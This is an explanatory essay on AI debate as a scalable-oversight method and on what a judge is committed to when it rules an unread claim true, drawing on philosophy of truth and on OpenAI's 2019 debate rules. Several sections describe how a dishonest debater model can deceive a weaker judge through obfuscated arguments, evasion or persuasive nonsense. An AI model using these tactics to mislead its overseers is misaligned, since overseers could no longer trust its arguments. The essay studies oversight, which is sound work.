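# What an AI judge is committed to when it rules that a debater's claim is true

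## How a judge decides a debate it has not read in full

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models debate a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so each debater has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case. Researchers hope this will teach the models to give true answers, including ones the judge could not have worked out alone.

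Debate is meant for situations in which the judge is weaker than the debaters. People can show a robot arm how to pick up a block, and they can rate a simulated robot's backflip without being able to do one. But they can't correct a system's answer when its flaw is too subtle for them to notice. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Two methods closely related to debate are amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to easier ones, and recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned easier evaluation tasks help people with harder ones.

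### One path through a tree of arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a simple game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge looks at the exchange and decides who wins. The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The method depends on the empirical claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

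"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is no reason to stop, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about passports, and just as sure of Alaska one statement later.

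The points and counterpoints that bear on a question form a tree, which branches wherever a debater could have said something else. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it. In a debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, the debaters don't list Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because they have conceded that their first answer was not the best, and a debater who finds a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments need not answer the others. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games. An amateur who watches two professionals play one game can still count the score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

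The question or the answer may be too long for the judge to read. If a debater's answer is a hundred-page report on monetary policy, the debaters can reveal small parts of it to the judge, who rules without seeing most of the report. This works only if the debaters cannot fake what they reveal.

Irving and colleagues tested a toy version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge picked the true digit in 88.9% of cases. Its accuracy was only 74.4% when the lying debater did not have to name a false digit in advance, so much of the gain came from holding the debaters to their opening claims. The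 experiment is weak evidence about people who judge prose, since no debater could lie about a pixel. For the human case, OpenAI's plain-language summary, *AI safety via debate* (2018), uses the more familiar comparison of expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

### What the PSPACE result claims

The 2018 paper also contains a theorem, which is the main reason to think that a weak judge could get so much out of one path. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Such a program can answer only fairly easy questions by itself. If a single model proposes answers and the program merely checks them, it reaches the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check once somebody has found them. An opponent adds another layer. With one statement *x* from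 Alice and one reply *y* from Bob, Alice has a winning statement when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when there is some *x* such that the judge *H*, given the question *q*, sides with her whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play by both debaters yields the right answer.

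A judge can settle a debate about how many primes are in a range without testing every number. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, so Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the count from 12 to 15, so she splits it into one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair, so she has to say which number is prime, and she says 15. The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. The judge has checked some addition and one number out of sixteen. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too many for anyone to test, the debate would need only a hundred halvings.

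The example also shows that Bob has to know where the lie is. If he had disputed the lower half, where Alice's count was right, she could have answered truthfully from then on and won with a false total. Alice can also lose with the correct total of six if she wrongly splits it into five and one. The outcome is a reliable guide to the total only when both debaters play well, so the theorem gives them unlimited computing power and assumes they play optimally. It also assumes that the judge never errs on the final check. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only".

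Later theory still had the judge read only a small part of the debate, but questioned the assumption that debaters have unlimited running time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems, the judge need inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that the original definition limits the judge's running time but not the debaters'. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that once debaters are limited too, a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, which is a flawed argument so large or confusing that the opponent cannot find the flaw with feasible effort.

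Real judges also err, and debate does not help all of them. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### A dispute over a pull request

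*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate closer to everyday work. One debater writes a long, complex pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program's code that somebody has to approve before it goes in. The other debater reviews the code and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying that the library function does not behave as the coding debater claims. The coding debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version actually running in the production environment differs from that documentation. The judge can quickly look up the version and rule without having read or understood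 the pull request.

To understand a ruling like this, whatever the exact rules of the debate, we can ask what the judge read, what it ruled, what justifies relying on the parts it did not read, and what follows if those parts are false.

The judge read a narrow claim about a library version, and perhaps the few statements that led to it. The unread content is the part of a claim or its supporting argument that the judge did not examine before ruling. Here, that is nearly all the code, including every function the reviewer never mentioned. The judge's ruling is close to what philosophers call blind truth ascription, which means calling a statement true without knowing what it says.

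The judge's decision is the verdict. Say that the production version matches the documentation and the judge rules for the coding debater. That ruling might amount to any of these:

- an assertion that the pull request is correct;
- a report that the coding debater won under the rules;
- a reward, a number that goes into the training of both models.

Debate papers switch between these with little comment. In the 2018 game, the judge decides which debater wins. In the digit experiment, the judge compared only the two digits the debaters had named, so a win for "5" over "6" meant that 5 fitted the visible pixels better than 6 did, not that the digit was a 5. Under the instructions for AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge decides which answer is correct and gives each a probability. This is closer to asserting that an answer is true, but a judge who gives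 an answer 80% has not called it true.

When a verdict is used as a reward, it may have very little connection to anything a person has claimed. In the formal game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define for the pull-request paper, the verdict is a number between −1 and 1. One debater receives that number and the other receives its negative. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also treats debate as a way of labelling answers for training, and examines whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers better with a debate than without one. Irving and colleagues expected that people would not have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. A verdict can therefore count even if no person has looked at the pull request or the debate about it.

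Even a correct verdict covers only the claim in dispute, so a judge that rules that the code is correct does not endorse everything the coding debater said. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments, and can use that choice to convey information the judge never set out to assess.

### What the judge relies on and answers for

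The version check shows only that one objection failed, so by itself it supports very little of the code. The judge's justification for relying on the claim must come mostly from believing that the other debater, the reviewer, wanted to win, could have found a worse bug if there was one, and would have raised it. If the reviewer was careless or not capable enough, the judge loses that justification and may be unable to detect the problem from the library version.

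A ruling for the reviewer requires the judge to assume less. If the production version does differ from the documentation, the coding debater's defence of one function fails, and a single incorrect function would make the claim that the whole pull request is correct false. The judge still has to assume some things without checking them, such as that the library call affects the value the function returns. A library that departs from its documentation might also return the right value anyway.

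It also matters what a protocol guarantees about a single case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if training leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. This gives the judge something like a track record, but the verdict on this particular pull request could still be wrong. Li and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee. Under their assumptions, an honest opponent can beat a false claim with very high probability on each question.

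Suppose the judge ruled for the coding debater and, a month later, a different function in the pull request corrupts customer records. Whether the judge has anything to take back depends on what its verdict committed it to, meaning what it must stand by, or retract if it proves false. Philosophers have developed this idea of commitment for assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, distinguishes two versions. Charles Sanders Peirce modeled assertion on the sworn affidavit, so whoever asserts something accepts a penalty, if only to their reputation, if it turns out to be untrue. For Robert Brandom, an assertion licenses other people to build on the claim and obliges the speaker to answer proper challenges to it. The speaker can give reasons, defuse the challenge,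 or end the obligation by retracting the claim.

On either version, a judge who asserted that the pull request was correct has a claim to retract. A judge who only reported that the coding debater won does not, because that report was true. A reward is neither true nor false, so there is nothing in it to retract, but it has already pushed the model towards writing code like the function that failed, and the judge can't undo that training by admitting the mistake. Penalties alone don't show whether a verdict was an assertion, a report or a reward. Peirce noticed that a person who accepts a bet becomes liable without asserting anything, and a judge who is rewarded for accuracy may be in the same position.

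A judge can also be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. A judge who tosses a coin and then announces that the code is correct is as responsible for that announcement as one who had good reason to trust the reviewer.

Papers on debate rarely describe a ruling as a commitment by the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions only the debaters' commitments, which they create by making high-level claims that can later prove false. The advance commitment in the digit experiment also bound the debaters. Protocols specify what the judge sees, how the judge decides and what payoff follows. Readers have to infer what the judge vouches for from those rules and from whether anyone then treats the ruling as a reason to merge the code.

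## Calling a statement true without knowing what it says

The philosopher Paul Grice imagined someone who says that a policeman's statement was true without knowing what the statement was. The speaker might believe that policemen always tell the truth, that this policeman does, or that he could hardly have said anything false in the circumstances. The statement turns out to be "Monkeys can talk." In *Studies in the Way of Words* (1989), Grice argued that the speaker was never committed to the claim that monkeys can talk. A debate judge who checks one line of a long answer and rules that the whole answer is true is in a similar position, although the judge has at least watched someone try to find fault with it.

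### Strawson and Grice on "true"

Grice was arguing against P. F. Strawson's article "Truth" (1949). Strawson agreed with the philosopher Frank Ramsey that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" asserts no more than "Caesar was murdered," but thought Ramsey had overlooked that people don't use the two sentences interchangeably. It would be odd to remark "It is true that it is raining" if nobody had mentioned rain. On Strawson's account, people who call a statement true are doing something with it, such as endorsing, confirming or conceding it. The encyclopedia article *Performative Theory of Truth* explains that he compared "true" with "ditto." If Ann says the shop is shut and Ben says "Ditto," he asserts at most that the shop is shut, and does not describe Ann's assertion.

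Grice had two objections to the view that calling a statement true amounts to asserting it. First, people often use "true" without endorsing anything. Someone who says "If it is true that it's raining, we should stay in" has not agreed that it is raining. Second, suppose someone calls a policeman's statement true without knowing that the policeman said monkeys can talk. If the view is right, the speaker has asserted that monkeys can talk, and is presumably committed to it. Grice thought the speaker was not committed to it. On learning what the policeman said, the speaker might say "Well, I was wrong," but would not say "I withdraw that," because, as Grice put it, "I never was committed to it."

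This is weak evidence, since it rests on what one philosopher, Grice, thought a person would say, and he added a "perhaps." The speaker also admits to having been wrong to call the policeman's statement true, and has to withdraw that claim. Grice's point is only that withdrawing it is different from withdrawing a claim about monkeys. 3:16 AM's *Strawson on Truth and Belief* recounts that Strawson abandoned his 1949 theory from the mid-1950s and presented himself as simply holding Ramsey's view, though he may have had other reasons for the change. That would not have satisfied Grice, who thought the policeman example was a problem for Ramsey too.

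Grice said that he could commit himself to the contents of the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's sixteenth-century statement of doctrine, without knowing what they say. The Church long required its clergy to subscribe to the Articles, and the purpose of subscribing is to bind oneself to the whole document, so a clergyman who reads them years later and rejects one has something to withdraw. Ticking a box to accept a website's terms works in much the same way. A passing remark about a policeman presumably differs because the speaker isn't undertaking anything of that kind.

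So to work out what a judge is committed to, we need to know both how much it read and whether its ruling is more like a signature or a remark.

### Endorsing what one cannot repeat

The strongest opposition to Grice comes from deflationism, the view that truth is nothing more than the equivalence between calling a claim true and making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) distinguishes transparent uses of "true," which spell out the claim, from opaque ones such as "My conjecture is true," which don't. In a transparent use, we can drop "it is true that" and lose nothing. Dropping "is true" from "My conjecture is true" leaves only "My conjecture," which is not a sentence.

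Most deflationists think that we have the word "true" because of sentences we cannot reduce in this way. Suppose Jones decides that Smith is always right. To state what Jones believes without the word "true," we would have to say that if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, and so on for everything Smith might ever say. With the word, we can just say "Everything Smith says is true." On this view, blind truth ascription is one of the main purposes of the word. If people say "What he said is true" to endorse a claim they can't repeat, it would be strange if being unable to repeat the claim kept them from endorsing it.

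Ramsey had his own way of handling these sentences. He read "B is true," where B is somebody's belief, as

∃*p* (*B* is a belief that *p*, and *p*),

or in words, there is something that B is a belief in, and things are that way. Applied to the policeman, this gives "There is something the policeman stated, and it is so." A person can assert that without asserting anything about monkeys. Grice assumed that on Ramsey's theory the speaker asserts whatever the policeman stated, but Ramsey's formula doesn't seem to require this.

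The prosentential theory is harder to reconcile with Grice. Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap developed it in 1975. On their theory, "that is true" stands in for a sentence as a pronoun stands in for a noun. Suppose a receptionist says that Dr Okafor's daughter telephoned, and a colleague who has never heard of the daughter replies, "She'll call again." The word "she" still refers to the daughter. In the same way, when a listener replies "That is true" to an assertion, the reply takes its content from the assertion, so both speakers have asserted the same thing.

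Robert Brandom extended the theory to cases in which the speaker only names or describes what somebody said. He treats "is true" as an operator that applies to an expression picking out a sentence someone has produced, and the result takes its content from that sentence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this covers "Goldbach's Conjecture is true." The conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, so someone who calls it true while knowing only its name has said something with that content. By the same reasoning, the person who vouched for the policeman said something with the content that monkeys can talk.

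One objection to the theory is that "true" seems to describe things, in both grammar and reasoning. If the policeman's statement was true, and his statement was the shortest one made that day, then the shortest statement made that day was true. That looks like ordinary reasoning about a thing's properties. Even if Brandom is right about content, that doesn't refute Grice. On Brandom's account of assertion, a speaker must answer proper challenges. If the policeman said that monkeys can talk, someone who calls his statement true without having heard it can explain only why they trusted him, not why they think monkeys can talk.

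### From "C is true" to what C says

The disagreement is easier to locate if we write out the reasoning that leads from a verdict to the content of the claim. Let C be the name of the claim:

1. C is true.
2. C says that *p*.
3. The claim that *p* is true if and only if *p*.
4. Therefore, *p*.

Line 3 is an instance of the T-schema, also called the equivalence schema. The logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to yield every instance of his version of it. Horisk (2005), in *What Should Deflationism Be When It Grows Up?*, uses Boyle's Law as an example. People who know the law only by name can call it true. When they learn it says the product of pressure and volume is constant for an ideal gas, they can conclude that the product is constant.

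A judge who hasn't read C has line 1 but not line 2. The schema in line 3 doesn't help, because it applies equally to every claim and so doesn't identify which one C is. The judge therefore can't reach line 4. It remains unclear whether the judge isn't committed to *p* or is committed to it without knowing.

Ignorance by itself doesn't remove a commitment. If a mathematician asserts some axioms, we would normally hold her to a theorem that follows from them, even if she has never thought of it. But the theorem follows from the axioms alone, whereas *p* doesn't follow from "C is true" alone, because C might have said something else. The judge is more like someone who says, "The winner of yesterday's marathon trained hard." If the winner was Peter, who hardly trained, then Peter's lack of training makes the statement false, but the speaker wasn't making a claim about Peter in particular.

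If a judge rules that C is true and is then told that C says that monkeys can talk, it can accept that they can, withdraw its verdict, or dispute whether C says that. It cannot keep the verdict, agree about what C says, and deny that monkeys can talk. So a judge that doesn't know what C says has no duty to defend C's content yet, but it has already given up the freedom to reject that content and keep its verdict.

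Other people may know what a statement says even if the judge who calls it true does not. Suppose a judge rules that a pull request is correct. An engineer who has read the code can conclude that a particular function works, even if the judge never opened it. The judge has licensed the engineer to draw a conclusion that the judge couldn't have drawn. On Brandom's view, licensing other people in this way is central to assertion, which is a reason to hold the judge responsible for the function. On Grice's view, the engineer can complain only that the judge was wrong about the pull request.

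Horisk gives a case that favours the view that content carries over. Guy says that Hendrix excused himself to kiss "this guy." Skye mishears this as "the sky," says that what Guy said is true, and concludes that Hendrix wanted to kiss the sky. Horisk points out that Skye's endorsement, given Guy's words and the premise that people excuse themselves to do what they want, actually implies that Hendrix wanted to kiss this guy. What an endorsement implies depends on what was said, not on what the endorser thinks was said. A judge that misreads a debater's claim and rules it true has the same problem as Skye. Still, Skye would presumably say, as Grice's speaker does, that she had been wrong about what Guy said.

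### Why one form of deflationism has trouble with the derivation

Horisk's main argument is that disquotationalism, a popular kind of deflationism, cannot explain why the derivation works. Disquotationalists apply "true" to sentences and treat it as a device that cancels quotation marks. To say that "Snow is white" is true is just to say that snow is white. "Boyle's Law is true" has no quotation marks to cancel, so they treat it as shorthand for an endless list of alternatives:

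- Boyle's Law is "Grass is green," and grass is green; or
- Boyle's Law is "Pressure times volume is constant for an ideal gas," and pressure times volume is indeed constant for such a gas; or
- and so on, for every sentence.

Suppose we learn that Boyle's Law is the sentence about pressure and volume. This tells us that half of one item on the list is correct. The other half could still be false, because a different item could make the list true. To conclude that the other half is correct, we have to add that Boyle's Law is not "Grass is green," not "*e* = *mc*²," and so on through the list.

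A disquotationalist will naturally reply that this addition requires no further assumption, since if Boyle's Law is one sentence it can't be another. Horisk answers that "The pressure of an ideal gas varies inversely with its volume at constant temperature" is also Boyle's Law. We count the two sentences as one law because of what they mean, and disquotationalists want to explain truth without relying on meaning in this way. Field proposes grouping sentences by how a speaker's own mind processes them. Horisk argues that this doesn't help either, because someone hopeless at science may process no sentence as Boyle's Law, and then has nothing to endorse by calling the law true.

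Horisk's argument doesn't affect minimalists, deflationists who apply "true" to propositions rather than sentences, because they can use the four-line derivation as it stands. It doesn't affect the prosentential theory either. Disquotationalists can still agree that "Boyle's Law is true" and the endless list are true in the same circumstances, but Horisk denies that this is enough to explain the inference. Her argument matters for judges because it shows that the step from "something C says is so" to *p* assumes that C says that *p* and nothing else. A one-sentence claim may meet this condition, but a hundred-page report doesn't.

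### Reasoning about statements nobody has read

A judge can reason from "C is true" without knowing what the claim C says. Kentaro Fujimoto called such reasoning a blind argument in a 2022 article in *Mind*. *Truth and Finite Conjunction* (Luo, Horsten and Roberts, 2024) reproduces his three examples, which involve Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

In the simplest example, we know that all the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and that Amy wrote only such axioms in her notebook. We also know that if everything she wrote is true, then Cathy's only conjecture is true. It follows that Cathy's conjecture is true, and we can see this without knowing which axioms Amy chose or what Cathy conjectured.

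Another example works by contradiction. Beth's only claim denies a sentence in Amy's notebook, and her claim is true if Cathy's conjecture is true. If everything in the notebook is true, Beth's claim is false, so Cathy's conjecture can't be true. In the last example, Beth claims that the conjunction of everything in the notebook implies Cathy's conjecture. Amy copied only axioms, all of which are true, so if Beth's claim is true, Cathy's conjecture must be true too.

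Judges in debates often reason this way. A judge might hold that an answer is true if all its sub-claims are, that the opponent would have exposed any false sub-claim, and that the opponent exposed none, and so conclude that the answer is true. This reasoning is valid, and the judge can follow it without reading the sub-claims. But while Fujimoto's examples begin with axioms that everyone in the story can take to be true, the judge begins by assuming that the opponent was able and motivated to expose false sub-claims. The validity of the reasoning doesn't make that assumption any more likely to be true.

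The argument by contradiction also shows that a judge may have to retract a verdict on something it still hasn't read. Suppose it has ruled that everything in Amy's notebook is true and that Cathy's conjecture is true. When it learns how Beth's claim is related to both, it finds that the rulings conflict and has to give up at least one.

Fujimoto argued that these examples require the principle that a finite conjunction is true if and only if each of its members is true. In his first-order formulation, adding this principle to a standard theory of truth yields new theorems of arithmetic. This matters for deflationism because, if truth is as insubstantial as deflationists think, adding a theory of truth to arithmetic arguably shouldn't let us prove new facts about numbers. Luo and colleagues agree that all three arguments are valid but reply that the new theorems result from how Fujimoto defines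 finite collections. If finite collections are defined in second-order logic or set theory, the arguments remain valid without producing new theorems in the original language. *Blind Deduction and Syntax* (Fujimoto, 2025) raises two issues with their reply. The dispute is about the nature of truth, and neither side doubts that people can reason validly about statements they haven't identified.

### Accepting what one does not understand

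A judge may also read a claim without understanding it. *Stupefying* (Deigan 2022) describes people who accept assertions they don't understand. One was Eben Byers, who injured himself in a fall in 1928 and began taking Radithor, a tonic of radium dissolved in water, on his doctor's recommendation. Its promoters claimed that the "ionizing process of the Alpha rays" sent streams of renewed hormones through the body. Byers probably had only the vaguest idea what that meant, but he took about 1,400 bottles over two years, with terrible results.

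Deigan's milder example is a visitor to Ocracoke Island in North Carolina who asks about renting a cottage. A local advises against it, saying "Its pizer is all whopperjawed." The visitor says "Oh, okay" and asks about another cottage. In the local dialect, the sentence means that the porch is crooked. Unlike Byers, the visitor has the concepts needed to understand this and lacks only the words.

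Philosophers of language use "common ground" for what the people in a conversation publicly accept as it goes along. Deigan argues that once the visitor says "okay," the common ground includes the claim that the porch is crooked, even though the visitor doesn't know they have accepted that claim. They can accept it under a description such as "whatever the speaker just said." Deigan follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in using "accept" in a fairly weak sense, in which people accept a claim if they treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, even if they don't believe it.

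On one of two rival accounts, the visitor accepts only the part they understood, which is that something is wrong with the cottage. Deigan objects that the visitor might then ask, "Does the other cottage have a whopperjawed pizer, too?" If the visitor had accepted only that something was wrong, "Yes, its air conditioning is broken" would be a good answer, but it plainly isn't.

On the other account, the visitor accepts only that the local's sentence is true, whatever it means. This is close to how Grice would describe the person who vouched for the policeman. This account fits the follow-up question better, but Deigan objects that understanding comes in degrees. A doctor understands "You have arthritis" better than a patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in the thigh, and the patient understands it better than Byers understood alpha rays. There is no obvious point on this scale at which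 a listener would stop accepting claims about joints and start accepting claims about sentences. Deigan doesn't consider either rival hopeless. The objection also has less force against Grice, because the person who vouched for the policeman hadn't heard his statement, let alone partly understood it.

It can be sensible to accept a statement without understanding it. A patient may not follow a doctor's explanation of how a drug acts on their cells, but that hardly matters as long as the doctor is right. People can even be open about it and say, "I have no idea what that means, but yeah, sure." Deigan notes that this works when the obscure claim is a reason for some advice, because the listener can take the advice on trust. It doesn't work when the obscure words specify what the advice is. If a local tells a visitor to avoid "the house with the whopperjawed pizer", the visitor doesn't know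 which house to avoid. Similarly, a judge can accept an obscure argument for merging some code, but it can't merge the code if it can't tell which code the debater means.

Accepting obscure claims can also be dangerous, because speakers can use them to get listeners to accept claims they do understand. Someone who accepts the statement about alpha rays, and also accepts that Radithor is good for them if the statement is true, will conclude that they should drink Radithor. They can't easily object to either premise, since they can't tell what would count against the statement about alpha rays. They may also not want to ask, because questions take time, reveal ignorance and can look like a challenge to the speaker's authority. Deigan observes that quacks exploit this by talking impressive nonsense, which makes listeners think the speaker must know something they don't. A debater who aims to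 win would have the same reason to be obscure, unless the opponent could make the judge suspicious of the obscurity.

### Believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose

L. Jonathan Cohen drew a related distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe that *p*, in his sense, is to be disposed to feel that *p* is true when one considers the matter. To accept that *p* is to adopt a policy of using *p* as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. People can choose what to accept, but usually not what to believe. A lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent while believing the client is guilty.

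A judge's ruling looks more like acceptance than belief, because the judge has to choose a winner even if it is unsure. A company with a policy of merging whatever code the judge approves may merge code that the judge gives an 80% chance of being correct. The company then treats the code as correct for that purpose, without anyone having to be certain that it is.

The difference between belief and acceptance also matters when a judge approves many claims. Suppose it is 99% confident in each of a hundred steps, and errors in different steps are independent. The probability that all hundred are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The judge can reasonably believe each step and still doubt that the whole argument is free of error. But on Cohen's account, someone who accepts a set of premises is committed to accepting what follows from them. If the judge uses all hundred steps as premises, it has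 to either accept their conjunction too or stop using some of them.

A judge that doesn't know what C says can still accept C, meaning it adopts a policy of treating C as true, and it can act on that policy by approving C or relying on it in a blind argument. But it can't use *p* as a premise until it learns that *p* is what C says.

### Three answers for a judge

Suppose a judge's ruling asserts something, though some people would deny this when the judge is a model. Then there are at least three things a judge who calls C true without reading it might be committed to.

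The judge might be *committed to the content*. If C says that monkeys can talk, the judge has vouched for that, just as if it had read C aloud. Brandom's account of inherited content supports this answer, and so does the fact that other people can use the verdict as a reason to believe *p*. It also fits rulings that work like a signature on the Thirty-Nine Articles. But a judge that approved a hundred-page report on monetary policy would be vouching for every sentence in it, including sentences it would have rejected if it had read them. Asked for a reason to believe one of them, it could only say that nobody successfully challenged the report.

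It might be *committed only to there being some truth the debater stated*:

∃*p* (*C* says that *p*, and *p*).

This adapts Ramsey's formula, and it explains why the person who vouched for the policeman never said anything about monkeys. The adapted formula is also strong enough if C makes a single claim, because that claim must then be true. But it is far too weak if C is a long report, which could get its page numbers right and everything else wrong without the judge having to retract anything.

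For a report, we would want something closer to "Everything C says is true":

∀*p* (if *C* says that *p*, then *p*).

One false sentence is then enough to make the verdict wrong. But this formula is also true when C says nothing. Horisk describes a mathematician, Smith, who leads people to think he has proved a new theorem when there isn't one. "Smith's Theorem is true" shouldn't count as true just because there is no theorem to be false. A judge that approves an unread reference, such as a citation to a document that may not exist, must therefore also be committed to C saying something.

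Or the judge might be *committed conditionally*. If C turns out to say that *p*, the judge must accept *p* or take back its verdict. Grice's speaker behaves this way. They have no view about monkeys to defend until they learn what the policeman said. They can't ignore it then, and they say that they were wrong.

The conditional answer differs from commitment to the content only if "turns out" means that the judge, or someone who can hold it to account, finds out what C says. If it meant only that C does say that *p*, the condition would already be met when the judge gave its verdict, and the judge would be committed to *p* from the start. So on the conditional answer, the judge has a duty to retract only once somebody reads C or notices that the verdict conflicts with another one. If nobody ever reopens its cases, the judge could approve any number of false claims without ever having to retract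 one.

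## OpenAI's 2019 debate rules: conceded objections and unread references

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles to find out which rules make honesty the winning strategy. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater argued for the right answer and another for a worse one, and a judge who found the physics confusing had to choose between them. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, sets out the resulting rules, including what the judge should assume about claims it hasn't checked.

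The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-text debates fell short of this even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or go back to the most persuasive part of their case, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team designed the new rules to force the debaters to narrow their dispute until the judge could settle it.

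### How a round works

A debate under these rules goes as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write at the same time, and each gives two to four smaller claims in support. Each debater's whole argument has to fit into 250 characters, about the length of two sentences.
2. Each debater objects to particular claims in the other's argument, or to the way the argument hangs together, again within 250 characters.
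3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they face. A debater who concedes an objection adds it to their own argument.
4. If any challenged objections remain, one of them becomes the topic of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When the debaters have conceded every objection, or the debate has reached its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. It may read earlier rounds for context. It rules on whether the claim together with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone.

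The rules don't specify who picks the objection in the fourth step. The team let the dishonest debater pick, which makes the test harder for the honest debater.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a count of the primes up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. To support this claim, the dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and the next round is about that count. The dishonest debater now claims there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater objects that there is only one. The judge checks 6 through 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules for the honest debater, who wins the whole debate.

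The judge has checked only that there is one prime from 6 to 10. That doesn't show that there are eight primes up to 20, or even that nine is wrong, because the dishonest debater might have undercounted by one somewhere else. To get the total, the judge also needs the counts that the dishonest debater's figures imply for the rest of the range, which are three primes up to 5 and four from 11 to 20. If the honest debater didn't object to those, the judge can add 3 + 1 + 4 and get 8. The verdict then depends on two counts that the judge never checked and has reason to trust only because nobody disputed them.

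### What the judge should assume

The judge can trust those numbers because, under the instructions, it assumes that at least one debater (in one place, "exactly one") never lies or misleads. If both debaters accept a claim, an honest debater accepts it, so the judge can take it to be true. If the judge catches one debater in a lie, the other must be the honest one and should win. The judge therefore doesn't have to weigh one long argument against another, which Barnes and colleagues think is much harder than spotting a lie.

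An honest debater can still be wrong. If both debaters think that 51 is prime, neither will object to a count of primes that includes it, although 51 is 3 times 17. The judge can infer that a claim is true from both debaters accepting it only if the honest debater also knows the subject.

Barnes and colleagues admit that the assumption of honesty may be false, but defend it by its effect on the debaters. If a judge who makes the assumption prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, then honesty is the best strategy, however the judge would treat two liars. This is a good reason to give the judge the instruction, but it is not evidence that either debater in a particular debate is honest. The judge accepts a premise without having to believe it, as Cohen's lawyer does.

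The defence also works better for the end of training than for the start, when both debaters may be lying. A judge that reliably prefers only complete honesty doesn't reward a model for lying less, so the model may never learn to be honest. Barnes and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A commenter on their writeup suggested that the debater who tells more blatant lies will usually get caught first, which would favour the less dishonest one. The commenter added that much depends on how judges treat a lie about something irrelevant.

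If a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume that it would more likely than not have accepted any of those objections as valid had it heard a debate on it, and that no other claim faces an obvious objection it would probably have accepted. Both assumptions are about what would have persuaded the judge. A judge that follows them can say that it would probably have accepted a conceded objection, which is a weaker claim than saying that the objection is correct.

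The rule about conceded objections is hard to reconcile with the rule about agreement. A debater who concedes an objection adds it to their own argument, so both debaters now accept it. The objection is therefore true under the rule about agreement, but the rule about concession implies only that the judge would more likely than not have accepted it.

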